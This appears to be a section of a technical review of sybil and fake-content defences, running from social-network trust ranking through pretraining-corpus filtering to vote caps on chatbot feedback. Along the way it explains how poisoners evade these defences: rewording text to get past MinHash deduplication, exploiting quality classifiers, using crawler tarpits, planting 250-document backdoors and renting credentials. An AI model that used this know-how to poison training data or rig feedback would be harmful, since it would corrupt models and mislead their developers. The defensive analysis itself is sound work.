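| B, honest | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| C, honest, checked | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| D, honest, checked | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
| E, honest | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
| F, sybil | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| G, sybil | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| H, sybil | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| I, sybil | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |

Every honest account scores at least 30 and every sybil at most 18. The process has to stop early because trust keeps flowing across the attack edge, and after more than 50 steps every account in the example scores 27. Dividing by the number of links is also necessary, because in the long run an account's trust depends only on how many links it has. Without the division, F, G and I would end up with 81 units each and outrank the honest accounts A and D, which would have 54.

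Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with about 11 million accounts. Tuenti's staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. The team estimated from samples that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. When staff relied on user reports, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake, so the ranking let them find about 18 times as many fakes in the same time. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what share of them SybilRank found.

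### How many sybils each attack edge lets in

An earlier system, which Yu, Gibbons and colleagues presented in *SybilLimit* (2008), puts a mathematical limit on the number of sybils that members accept. It was designed for networks with no central operator, where each member decides whom to accept. Like its predecessor SybilGuard, it sends out routes that pass from friend to friend according to fixed rules at each account. A member accepts a stranger if their routes meet and the stranger has registered an identity where they do. Routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on, so all the routes through one attack edge merge, and the sybils behind it can register in only a few places.

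The result is a bound on how many sybils an honest member accepts:

accepted sybils = O(g log n)

Here g is the number of attack edges and n the number of honest members. The formula doesn't depend on how many sybils the attacker creates. In a simulated network of a million honest members, each attack edge let in about ten sybils, compared with nearly 2,000 under SybilGuard. An attacker would therefore need almost 100,000 attack edges before the accepted sybils outnumbered the honest members. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on the same property of social networks can improve on this by more than a factor of log n. SybilRank similarly guarantees that only O(g log n) sybils can outrank honest users, provided that the attack edges are randomly placed.

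SybilLimit's guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each link must represent real trust between people who know each other. The number of attack edges must be small relative to n / log n. The honest part of the network must also be "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk of about log n steps can end up almost anywhere in it, so honest people aren't split into groups joined by only a few links. Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough in data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science co-authors. Later measurements cited by Cao and colleagues found slower mixing in some networks.

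### Honest communities also have bottlenecks

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilLimit with three similar systems and found that all four essentially ranked the community around a trusted account above everyone else. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities did about as well.

This causes problems when honest people form several communities. The researchers simulated 512 honest accounts and attached 256 sybils through 40 random attack edges. They then rearranged the honest links, keeping the same number, until the honest accounts had split into two halves with only five links between them. By then the sybils had more links to the trusted account's half than the other honest half did, and all four systems performed close to chance. Across eight real networks, the correlation between the strength of community structure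 and the systems' AUC was −0.81. When the sybils could place their links near the trusted account in a network of graduate students on Facebook, the AUC fell well below 0.5, which means the systems were admitting sybils ahead of honest students.

SybilRank was partly a response to this. Its designers first found the communities, then made sure each large one included accounts checked by hand, which took about 100 inspections at Tuenti. This helps with communities the operator knows about, but a small, isolated group with no checked account can still look like a sybil cluster. So can people who have just joined, which is why the team at Tuenti left very recent accounts out of the ranking.

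*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) challenged the other main assumption, that sybils have few honest friends. The study covered about 660,000 accounts that Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, had banned as fake. Between 70% and 80% of them (the paper gives both figures) had no links to any other known sybil. They had befriended ordinary users instead, often by choosing popular people and using photos of attractive young men and women.

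Even the connected sybils didn't form a cluster that these defences could find. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links between them and 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 per account. The order in which the links formed suggested that most links between sybils were accidental, made when the operators' software looked for popular accounts and found other sybils. At ten sybils per attack edge, SybilLimit's bound would permit nearly 100 million fakes in this network, so it would offer no protection.

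The sample may exaggerate the pattern a little. About 100,000 of the accounts came from the researchers' own detector, which looked for accounts whose friends don't know each other, so it was less likely to catch sybils in tight clusters. But the other 560,000 came from the company's earlier methods, and the detector's bias is unlikely to account for millions of attack edges.

Tuenti's results were better partly because it was invitation-only. Every fake account there was linked to whoever had invited it, and Cao and colleagues found that the fakes were densely connected to one another. How well friendship-based defences work therefore depends heavily on how people join a network and how hard it is for them to form links.

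### When making friends is cheap

Users of the social network Renren accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% from normal users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues built a detector that used this difference, along with how often an account sent requests and whether its friends knew each other. On 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes and flagged 0.5% of the real ones. At those rates, if one account in 200 were fake, about half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

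Later systems also used people's reactions. *SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) added negative user feedback to the social graph. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a Facebook system that looks at whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond. The system reached an AUC above 0.9 after only a few requests. *Integro* predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fake accounts and gives their links much less weight before it spreads trust. It ranked accounts better than SybilRank at Tuenti, and in theory its predictions only have to be better than random.

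All of these systems treat a person's judgement of a stranger as evidence, and their designers tested them before chatbots could hold a long, friendly conversation. An AI agent could comment on someone's posts for a month before sending a friend request. If that raised the acceptance rate from 26% to the normal 79%, the operator would need about 127 requests to make 100 friends instead of 385, and most of the rejections that exposed sybils would disappear. Predicting who is likely to befriend a fake would also become harder if almost anyone might.

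In the nine-account example, three more links are enough to spoil the ranking. Suppose each of the other three sybils befriends one honest account, adding the links A–G, D–H and C–I. After four steps, G and F rank above C, an account that staff had checked by hand, and E drops to second from last. The AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.60.

Experiments are still needed to test whether people would accept AI agents this readily, because the agents in the Moltbook data and in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues dealt mostly with other agents. An operator could protect a network by counting only links that are harder to earn. Cao and colleagues suggest using only friendships in which each person has placed the other in a close circle, and an operator could go further and ask for links that people make in person. Either rule would leave newcomers and isolated people with little trust.

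### Capping votes without finding the sybils

A platform that counts votes doesn't need to identify fake accounts if it can limit how many votes they add. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that sets this limit using the links in a social network. Each vote must travel along links from the voter to a trusted account, the collector, and every link has a limited capacity. If each link could carry only one vote, an operator with 10,000 sybils and ten attack edges (links to honest accounts) could deliver at most ten votes.

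If every link carried only one vote, the collector could never receive more votes than it has friends. SumUp therefore gives the links close to the collector more capacity. If it expects about six votes, for example, the collector might hand out six tickets, three to each of two friends. Each friend keeps one and passes the other two on, and this continues outwards until the tickets run out. Past the collector's own links, a link's capacity is one plus the number of tickets sent along it. Links farther out, which no tickets reach, carry one vote each, and most attack edges should be among them. If more votes arrive than expected, the system doubles the number of tickets and starts again.

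For a network without strong bottlenecks and attack edges in random places, Tran and colleagues prove that

expected fake votes = g × (1 + O((C / n) × log C))

where C is the number of tickets and n the number of accounts. When few people vote on any one item, C / n is tiny and each attack edge is worth about one vote. In simulations on data from YouTube, Flickr and an artificial network, SumUp kept fake votes to about that level and counted over 90% of honest votes, as long as fewer than 1% of honest users voted. On real votes from Digg, a news-ranking site, it picked out hundreds of suspicious articles that the site had marked as popular. The team checked a sample by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of a sybil attack.

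The guarantee holds only on average, and an attacker who befriends someone next to the collector can do far more damage. To limit this, SumUp penalises every link on a vote's path when the collector marks that vote as malicious. The penalties reduce a link's share of tickets and eventually remove it. Penalising the account would be useless because the operator could replace it, whereas replacing a lost attack edge requires another friendship.

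SumUp also uses at most three links for any one account by default. Ordinary users still have a reason to cheat, because someone with three usable links could create two extra identities and cast three votes.

Easily made friendships weaken this defence too, but more gradually than they weaken SybilRank. To cast the 300 fake votes that cut a model's lead in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the operator would need 300 attack edges, spread over at least 100 accounts. At the Renren acceptance rate, getting those edges would take about 1,150 friend requests.

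### Making accounts earn their influence

Many rating systems have no friendships to use. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), give each account influence in proportion to how useful its past ratings have been. Their system predicts whether a particular person will like an item and adjusts the prediction as other people's ratings come in. When that person finally rates the item, the system can calculate whether each earlier rating brought the prediction closer to the truth or moved it away. It then limits the account's next rating:

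possible harm from the next rating ≤ c / n + benefit of the account's earlier ratings

An operator with up to n identities can therefore do at most c of total damage, measured as added prediction error. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account can do at most 0.001 of damage. An operator can gain influence by rating honestly and then use it to rate dishonestly, but by then the accounts have helped at least as much as they can harm, apart from the small starting allowance.

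This also means the system ignores most of what honest newcomers say at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(n / c). To see why the bound is logarithmic, suppose each accurate rating doubles an account's allowance. Growing from 0.001 to 1 then takes about ten ratings, and from 0.000001 to 1 about 20, so protecting against 1,000 times as many sybils requires only about ten more ratings from each honest rater.

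They also prove that some loss of this size is unavoidable, because a few ratings can't distinguish a knowledgeable person from a lucky guesser. No useful system can therefore withstand unlimited sybils, since it would have to ignore honest raters completely. The influence limiter still needs a separate way to keep n finite.

The rule counts all errors equally, which an attacker can exploit. An account could rate a hundred kitchen gadgets accurately, then use the influence it gains on the one product its operator cares about. Tran and colleagues avoided positive feedback in SumUp for this reason. A language model makes the strategy easier because it can produce sensible ratings of many ordinary items. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami left open the problem of an attacker who misleads the system now to profit from the errors that later ratings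 cause.

The other requirement is a trustworthy answer to compare ratings with. A film recommender can use the person's own later rating, but a disputed political claim may have no such answer. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when their tastes conflict. That suits a community where people decide whom to deal with, but a developer training one chatbot for everybody still has to decide whose ratings count.

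### What an extra account costs

Most platforms simply try to make accounts expensive, by asking for a phone number, a payment card or a test that is hard for software. A rough formula shows why the price of an account means little by itself:

cost per fake action = price of the account / number of actions before the platform closes it

If an account costs $5 and posts 50 fake reviews before the platform closes it, each review costs ten cents. Closing it after two reviews raises that to $2.50. Higher account prices also make detection easier, because operators reuse expensive accounts.

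The checks are often weaker than they seem. If a user has to show a phone number only once, an operator can use the same number on the next site, which is the weakness Douceur's puzzle has when the tests aren't simultaneous. Even before AI could solve CAPTCHAs, an attacker could copy one onto another website and have that site's visitors solve it, as Yu and colleagues noted in 2008. People soon began selling ways around these barriers. Cao and colleagues cite a report of 1.5 million fake or stolen Facebook accounts on sale in February 2010, and Yang, Wilson and colleagues found software for running fake Renren accounts on sale for $37.

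A $5 fee per account would cost an operator with 1,000 accounts $5,000, but it would also apply to honest users. A million of them would owe $5 million in total, and many would leave instead of paying.

Requiring proof of purchase adds no expense for honest reviewers, who have already bought the product. But sellers can get around the requirement by refunding reviewers for real purchases. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied the Facebook groups described earlier, where Amazon sellers do this.

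The seller's loss is smaller than the refund. Suppose a gadget sells for $20, costs $6 to make and ship, and the marketplace keeps 15% of the price. The seller receives $17 from the sale, refunds the reviewer $20 and has spent $6, for a loss of $9. With a $5 commission for the reviewer, the verified review costs the seller $14.

Sellers evidently found such prices worth paying, even for some products that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose briefly after the purchases. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings on sales, and found that it was large. A proof-of-purchase rule therefore stops an operator from posting thousands of reviews for almost nothing, but it doesn't stop a seller who expects to earn more than $14 from each review.

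### One credential per person

A stricter approach gives every person one credential that they can't replace. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, would require issuers to give each eligible person at most one credential. Using the credential must not reveal who the person is or connect their activity on different websites.

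For example, a government could offer everyone with a tax number a credential to store on their phone. When a person joins a forum, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the person holds a valid credential and gives the forum a pseudonym that works only there. If the same person tries to join again, the forum gets the same pseudonym and can refuse the second account. Another website gets a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't match the two pseudonyms even if they cooperate with the issuer.

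Personhood credentials would limit the number of accounts per person and keep banned users from returning under new accounts. They wouldn't show whether a post is true or whether a person wrote it, since a holder can let a chatbot write everything. Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't forge such credentials because it can't appear in person at an office or break modern cryptography. They consider CAPTCHAs inadequate against capable AI, and say that phone numbers, card payments and selfie checks often fail on security, privacy or access.

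Anonymous credentials date from the 1980s, and governments have begun to build related systems. Adler and colleagues consider British Columbia's Person Credential particularly relevant and the European Union's digital identity wallets part of the same trend. Estonia's national identity card isn't an anonymous credential, because it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is acting.

Their paper allows for several issuers so that people can choose one they trust, but this weakens the limit. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person could open five accounts. That is still far fewer than Moltbook's average of 88, and a forum could lower the number by accepting fewer issuers.

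The more serious weakness is that real people can rent out their credentials. The issuer can limit how many credentials a person receives, but it can't stop someone else from deciding what that person posts. The Amazon groups show that large numbers of people will lend their real accounts to strangers for a small reward. If credential holders would each cast a vote for $10, 300 fake votes would cost $3,000, a small sum for a company whose product might benefit.

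Renting would still be harder than buying accounts is now. The operator would have to recruit a new person for every extra vote, and any of those people could report the scheme. Anyone the forum bans can't simply open another account, so recruits may ask for more money up front. The campaign would need about as many people as it pretends to have, which removes most of the advantage language models give an operator.

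A government that issues credentials could issue extra ones to its own staff, so a state-run campaign might not need to rent them. The privacy protections would make the extra credentials hard for a foreign website to recognise. To block campaigns such as the Pravda network, a website would have to decide which governments' credentials to trust, and refusing a government's credentials would exclude honest people in that country.

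Even an honest issuer would leave some people out, such as those without documents or a suitable phone. Adler and colleagues list equal access, free expression and the power of issuers among the problems designers must solve, and note that people under oppressive governments rely on anonymity to speak safely. Cryptography can keep a dissident's name separate from her posts, but she has to trust that it works, and the issuer may be the government she is criticising.

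Some people also have good reasons for using two accounts on one site. Viswanath and colleagues give the example of someone who posts videos under a pseudonym but rates other people's videos from a personal account. A site could allow this by letting each credential open several accounts and counting only one vote among them. But the site would then know that the accounts belong to the same person, which that person may have wanted to hide.

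## Protecting a pretraining corpus

A pretraining team can't ask the author of a web page for a credential. It also lacks account records, purchase records and reliable posting times, which review platforms rely on most. But a crawl contains other traces of who published a page, and each has a rough counterpart in review fraud.

| Trace | Counterpart in review fraud | Cost of changing it | Use on training data |
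| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain name | Account | About $10 a year for a new one | In use, as blocklists |
| Registration and hosting | Device and IP address | Some money and effort | An analogy; the main open pipelines don't use it |
| Links from other sites | Friendships and trust | Free from one's own sites, harder from others | Tested for quality, not against campaigns |
| Page template | Similar profiles | Minutes with a chatbot | An analogy |
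| Date first seen | Account age and bursts | Waiting, or buying an old domain | Proposed but untested |
| Near-duplicate text | Copied reviews | Almost nothing | In use and tested |

A domain is a poor substitute for an account, because one person can own a thousand domains and a million people can have blogs on the same one. The Pravda network's sites have been easy to group by name. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), the network's earlier sites combined "pravda-" with a country code. It later moved to dozens of subdomains of one central domain. A more careful operator could register a thousand unrelated domain names for about $10,000 a year.

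Common Crawl records the address of the server that sent each page, and a team can look up when each domain was registered. Sites that share a server and a registration date are suspicious in the same way as accounts that share a phone. But large hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers behind the same addresses, and privacy services hide many owners' names. Shared templates are visible only in the raw page code, so a team would have to compare templates before text extraction removes it.

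Crawl dates are of limited use because they record when the crawler visited a page, not when the page was published. The sudden rise in archived Pravda pages, for example, probably reflects a change in the crawler's priorities as well as the network's output. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. They haven't tested this, and it can't work for addresses that Common Crawl has never visited before, which make up a third of a monthly crawl.

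### Why rewording defeats duplicate removal

FineWeb, a public corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens, uses MinHash to find near-copies. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document, turns each run into a number with a hash function, and keeps the smallest number. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability J, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. FineWeb does this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group:

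P(match) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

Changing one word alters all five runs that contain it. The table shows what happens if an operator changes words at regular intervals in a long article.

| Words changed | Runs left intact | J | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 0.82 | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 75% | 0.60 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A language model that rewrites an article usually changes far more than one word in five. Comparing pages by meaning would catch more rewrites, but it would also remove many distinct pages, as the CuraWeb team's high false-positive rates show.

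In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in real crawls. They searched Common Crawl for output from Poison Fountain, the project that serves corrupted text to crawlers, and from two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain writes a new text for every request, and its 14 archived pages were all different. One tarpit, Nepenthes, had 495 distinct documents among 511 captures. The other, made by a blogger, reused a small stock of pages, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents.

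Some pipelines also let exact copies through. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes near-copies within each monthly crawl but not between crawls, because removing them across all crawls hardly improved the model. FineWeb works this way, so a fake page that stays online can enter the corpus several times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and estimated that removing duplicates across crawls would leave 58 million.

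### What a quality filter rewards

DCLM, a public project for comparing ways to filter training data, keeps the 10% of pages that a small classifier scores highest. The classifier's examples of good text were answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly chatbot answers. Like Olmo 3's classifier, it may therefore favour fluent pages even if they are false.

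Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,000 responses they collected from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three annotators read a sample of 322 and found that 68% contained at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic. The researchers then ran the text through reproductions of FineWeb, DCLM and an older pipeline called C4. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
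| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The fakes passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than raw pages did, but only 28% of the raw pages were in English, the language these pipelines select. If all the raw pages that passed were in English, about 31% of raw English pages passed FineWeb and 54% passed C4. By that estimate, the fakes passed FineWeb less often than raw English pages did and passed C4 about as often.

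DCLM's protection is weaker than its 0.1% pass rate suggests, because the reproduced pipeline also rejected nearly 99% of the pages already in FineWeb. Its classifier scored 42.6% of the fakes above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Across the pipelines, most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule that most words must contain a letter. Real technical documentation failed that rule even more often, and an operator would easily pass it by writing ordinary news prose.

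Whether a page passed a filter could depend more on its formatting than on its meaning. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and filled it with text from a simple random generator. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but 16.4% without the full stops. A pipeline for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, close to the 95.0% it passed of real code from GitHub. Two thirds of the sampled code documents contained errors. That pipeline takes code from repositories, so someone would first have to upload Poison Fountain's code to one.

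At least one tarpit page has reached a released corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one of the 36 Nepenthes tarpit pages that Common Crawl had archived in those crawls. They didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

A developer could have a language model check the facts on each page, and the pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* already scores factual accuracy. But when Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

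### Trust that follows links

TrustRank, which Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen published in 2004, applies an idea similar to SybilRank's to the web. People vet a small set of sites, and trust spreads from those sites along their links:

trust of p = α × sum over sites q linking to p of (trust of q / number of q's links) + (1 − α) × starting trust of p

Only vetted sites start with trust. Each site passes on a fraction α of its trust, typically 0.85, split equally among the sites it links to, so trust fades with distance. If a newspaper with a trust of 1 links to 50 sites, each gets 0.017 from it. If one of those is a blog with ten links of its own and no other source of trust, each site it links to gets 0.0014. A fake site therefore gains about 12 times as much trust from a link in the newspaper as from one on the blog. As with SybilRank, links between fake sites bring in no trust from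 outside.

The Pravda network already has many such links. *Link by link* (2025), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles in the year to July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible, and on only 3% did the writer explain that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. Sites that cited Pravda as a reliable source included The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes similar links in Wikipedia articles.

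TrustRank would pass trust along these links even when the author was warning readers, as NewsGuard was on the page that ISD examined. A related method spreads distrust backwards, from known bad sites to the sites that link to them, but it would penalise NewsGuard as well as the outlets that were fooled. A developer could have a language model read the sentence around each link and ignore links that criticise their target, but this wouldn't help with the 81% that don't.

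The modern method most similar to TrustRank combines links with page text and changes over time. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on monthly web graphs of 45 to 51 million domains. It classified sites as credible or not with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for an earlier method. But about 98% of the labelled domains came from phishing datasets, and phishing sites may look nothing like propaganda sites. In a separate, more relevant test on 11,520 news domains, the average error fell from 0.162 to 0.107 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1. These results are for rating websites, not for filtering a training corpus.

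Links also affect what enters the archive in the first place. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* ranks sites by harmonic centrality:

H(x) = sum over all other sites y of 1 / (number of links on the shortest path from y to x)

A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, and one that is two links away adds 1/2. If a million sites link to a newspaper and the newspaper links to x, x scores at least 500,000. An operator would need half a million sites to get the same score from direct links alone. The measure therefore resists link farms well, but a single careless link from a popular site can raise a score more than a very large farm can.

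*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that the crawler uses this ranking to decide which sites to visit and how deeply. In simulations that fetched 10% of the pages, a crawler that followed the ranking collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that chose sites at random, depending on the quality classifier. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

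Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each site, scoring them with a classifier, and fully crawling the best sites. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages as crawling every site to the same depth. The method could also help a fake-content campaign, because such classifiers can rate fluent fakes highly and the crawler would then collect the whole site. A developer who adopted it would need to check separately who runs the high-scoring sites.

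### Votes and stars as filters

Some developers have used other people's votes to find good pages. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and an open copy of the dataset, called OpenWebText, followed the same rule. Ostendorff lists this kind of selection and domain blocklists as the only signals close to web links that production pipelines use. Anyone with a few spare accounts can easily reach a score of three. Reddit can check its private records for vote fraud, but a developer who downloads the list of pages can't see those records.

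Reddit users also influence DCLM's filter through the forum answers used to train its classifier. Manipulating the filter this way would be much harder, because a few promoted answers would be only a tiny fraction of the training examples.

GitHub stars have the same weakness, as the millions of suspected fake stars described earlier show. Zhang and colleagues mention an existing tool that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, and its user could also buy stars. Stars may also be a poor measure of quality. In experiments for SantaCoder, a 2023 code model, training only on repositories with at least five stars made the model significantly worse.

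### Blocklists

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages with a filter to remove Russian state propaganda. Its developers removed the Pravda network, other domains sanctioned under EU law, and sites on public lists of disinformation sources. They believed they were the first to filter propaganda this way. The run shows that a developer can apply such a filter, but not how much it helps, because they did not train a comparison model without it or test for political bias.

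A blocklist works only for sites that somebody has already identified. France's Viginum agency exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, and the network expanded significantly within weeks, according to *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* from EDMO, a European group that monitors disinformation. Content from blocked sites can also reappear elsewhere. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how Pravda republishes material from sanctioned Russian outlets, which gets that material past a list of the original sites.

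In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained annotators had marked whether each page supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative. The list caught 35% of the supporting pages, and 43% of the pages it flagged supported the narrative. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

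Those numbers come from a harsh test of a blocklist, which is meant to find propaganda sites. One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions on Russia hurt Europe, which its author may sincerely believe. Removing every such page would filter out an opinion rather than a coordinated campaign. But campaign material also gets copied to ordinary sites, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese state media, and a blocklist of domains won't catch those copies either.

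The lists also depend on disputed judgements that can change quickly. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that rates governments' control over media outlets. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. A developer who followed the database would have started blocking old articles from the agency that it had kept a year earlier.

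### Caps, delays and audits

A limit on pages per domain would cut the English Pravda site's 40,000 archived pages to whatever number the developer chose. It would do much less against the simple backdoor that needed 250 documents. With a cap of ten pages per domain, an attacker would need 25 domains, which cost about $250 a year. Honest sites would lose far more pages. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive had about 2.1 billion pages on 33.1 million domains, so the same cap would keep at most 16% of the archive.

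The developer also has to decide what counts as one site. Giving each subdomain its own limit would allow the Pravda network dozens of allowances, while applying one limit to all subdomains of a domain would force unrelated blogs on a hosting service to share it. A limit per owner would be fairer, but identifying owners requires registration and hosting clues that an operator can hide. None of these limits stops someone who posts one comment on each of thousands of other people's sites.

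A developer could also wait a year before using pages from a new domain. The Pravda sites that Viginum exposed in February 2024 had become active in the second half of 2023, so a one-year delay would have kept them out until after the exposure. If nobody notices a campaign, its operator only has to wait and pay another year's fees, and an operator who buys an old domain avoids the delay completely. The training data would also lack a year of honest writing from new sites. The delay is therefore useful mainly because it gives investigators time to add sites to a blocklist.

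A random audit is very unlikely to catch a small campaign. If 250 fakes were among the 9.7 billion documents that remained after Olmo 3's deduplication, auditors would have to read about 27 million random documents for an even chance of seeing one. Auditing only the pages about a particular subject can work much better. If 300 pages in a corpus discuss an obscure company and 250 belong to a campaign, a random ten of those pages will include about eight fakes.

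The auditors could then check whether the pages that agree with each other also share hosts, templates or first-seen dates. This would be the nearest equivalent of JD.com's system for investigating reviews, and it relies on the claim itself, which a campaign can't easily vary. Choosing among millions of subjects would be difficult. Language models could do some of the reading, but GPT-5.4, the most precise model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, found only 69% of the pages supporting a narrative, and 27% of the pages it flagged didn't support it, though newer models may do better.

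The pages in a backdoor campaign must share a trigger, even though they have no common subject to search for, so a developer could look for rare phrases that appear on hundreds of otherwise unrelated sites. Product names and legal boilerplate would produce many false alarms, and an attacker could try to choose a trigger that resembles either.

### What small sites and languages lose

Most of these defences treat small, poorly connected websites as suspicious, but such sites are valuable training data. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of central and peripheral sites. The model trained on equal amounts of both averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for random sampling. Peripheral sites helped most with science, factual knowledge and common sense. Link-based ranking can also narrow the range of countries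 a corpus covers. In Ostendorff's simulation, it cut the number of top-level domains, such as .uk or .ge, from 422 to 223.

Independent publishers are also keeping their pages out of training data by blocking AI crawlers. Li and colleagues examined English pages in FineWeb from state-controlled outlets and from publicly funded but independent broadcasters. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in the 2013 crawls and 93% in 2025, and the latest jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. The two groups together still made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so this matters less for English than for languages with little text online.

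State media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur web pages in the multilingual corpus, and 58.5% of those pages came from controlled outlets. Blocking those outlets would remove about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages. Keeping them would give the governments behind them a large influence on a model's Uyghur training data. Campaigns also target small languages. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* (2025) describes a Georgian-language Pravda site, created in July 2024, that mostly copies articles from other outlets.

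A developer can filter by topic instead of removing whole outlets. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text this way because Russian law punishes people who oppose the war in Ukraine or speak openly about LGBT rights, which makes the surviving text on those topics one-sided. They acknowledge that their strict filtering may have removed cultural nuance, for example from forums. It may also have left the model with little Russian text on the topics that interest the Russian state, so any fake pages that passed the filter would probably have more influence.

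## Protecting human feedback and votes

A company that collects ratings of its own chatbot can see each rater's account, device, internet address, timing and past ratings. JD.com's investigators use much the same records to find fake reviews, and many of their methods should also work for finding fake ratings.

Shared IP addresses are one possible sign of coordination. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on two sites where people do small tasks for pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 of the 49 respondents had addresses closely related to another respondent's, compared with none of the 50 on Prolific. This may mean that some of the Mechanical Turk respondents worked together. A careful operator can hide related addresses by using residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary homes.

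The review graph is harder to adapt because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, while a product page stays the same for every reviewer. Two accounts in one campaign may therefore never rate the same item. The company would first have to group answers that make the same claim by comparing their meaning, the method that found reworded Telegram campaigns. It could then look for accounts that keep rewarding one claim. This requires analysing private conversations, and an honest user's question may be so unusual that there is little to compare it with. A leaderboard is easier to protect because many people vote on the same pairs of models.

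Honest disagreement is a bigger problem. In the 900-to-100 example, 100 honest people voted for answer b, so a platform that removed every vote for b would discard their votes along with the 300 fake ones.

### The value of a vote cap

Suppose the 300 fake votes came from ten accounts that cast 30 each. If the platform counts at most five votes per account, only 50 fake votes count. The result is then 900 to 150, and the gap is ln 6, or 1.79, instead of 0.81. To get all 300 fake votes counted, the operator needs 60 accounts, so the cap raises the cost of the attack only by the price of 50 more accounts.

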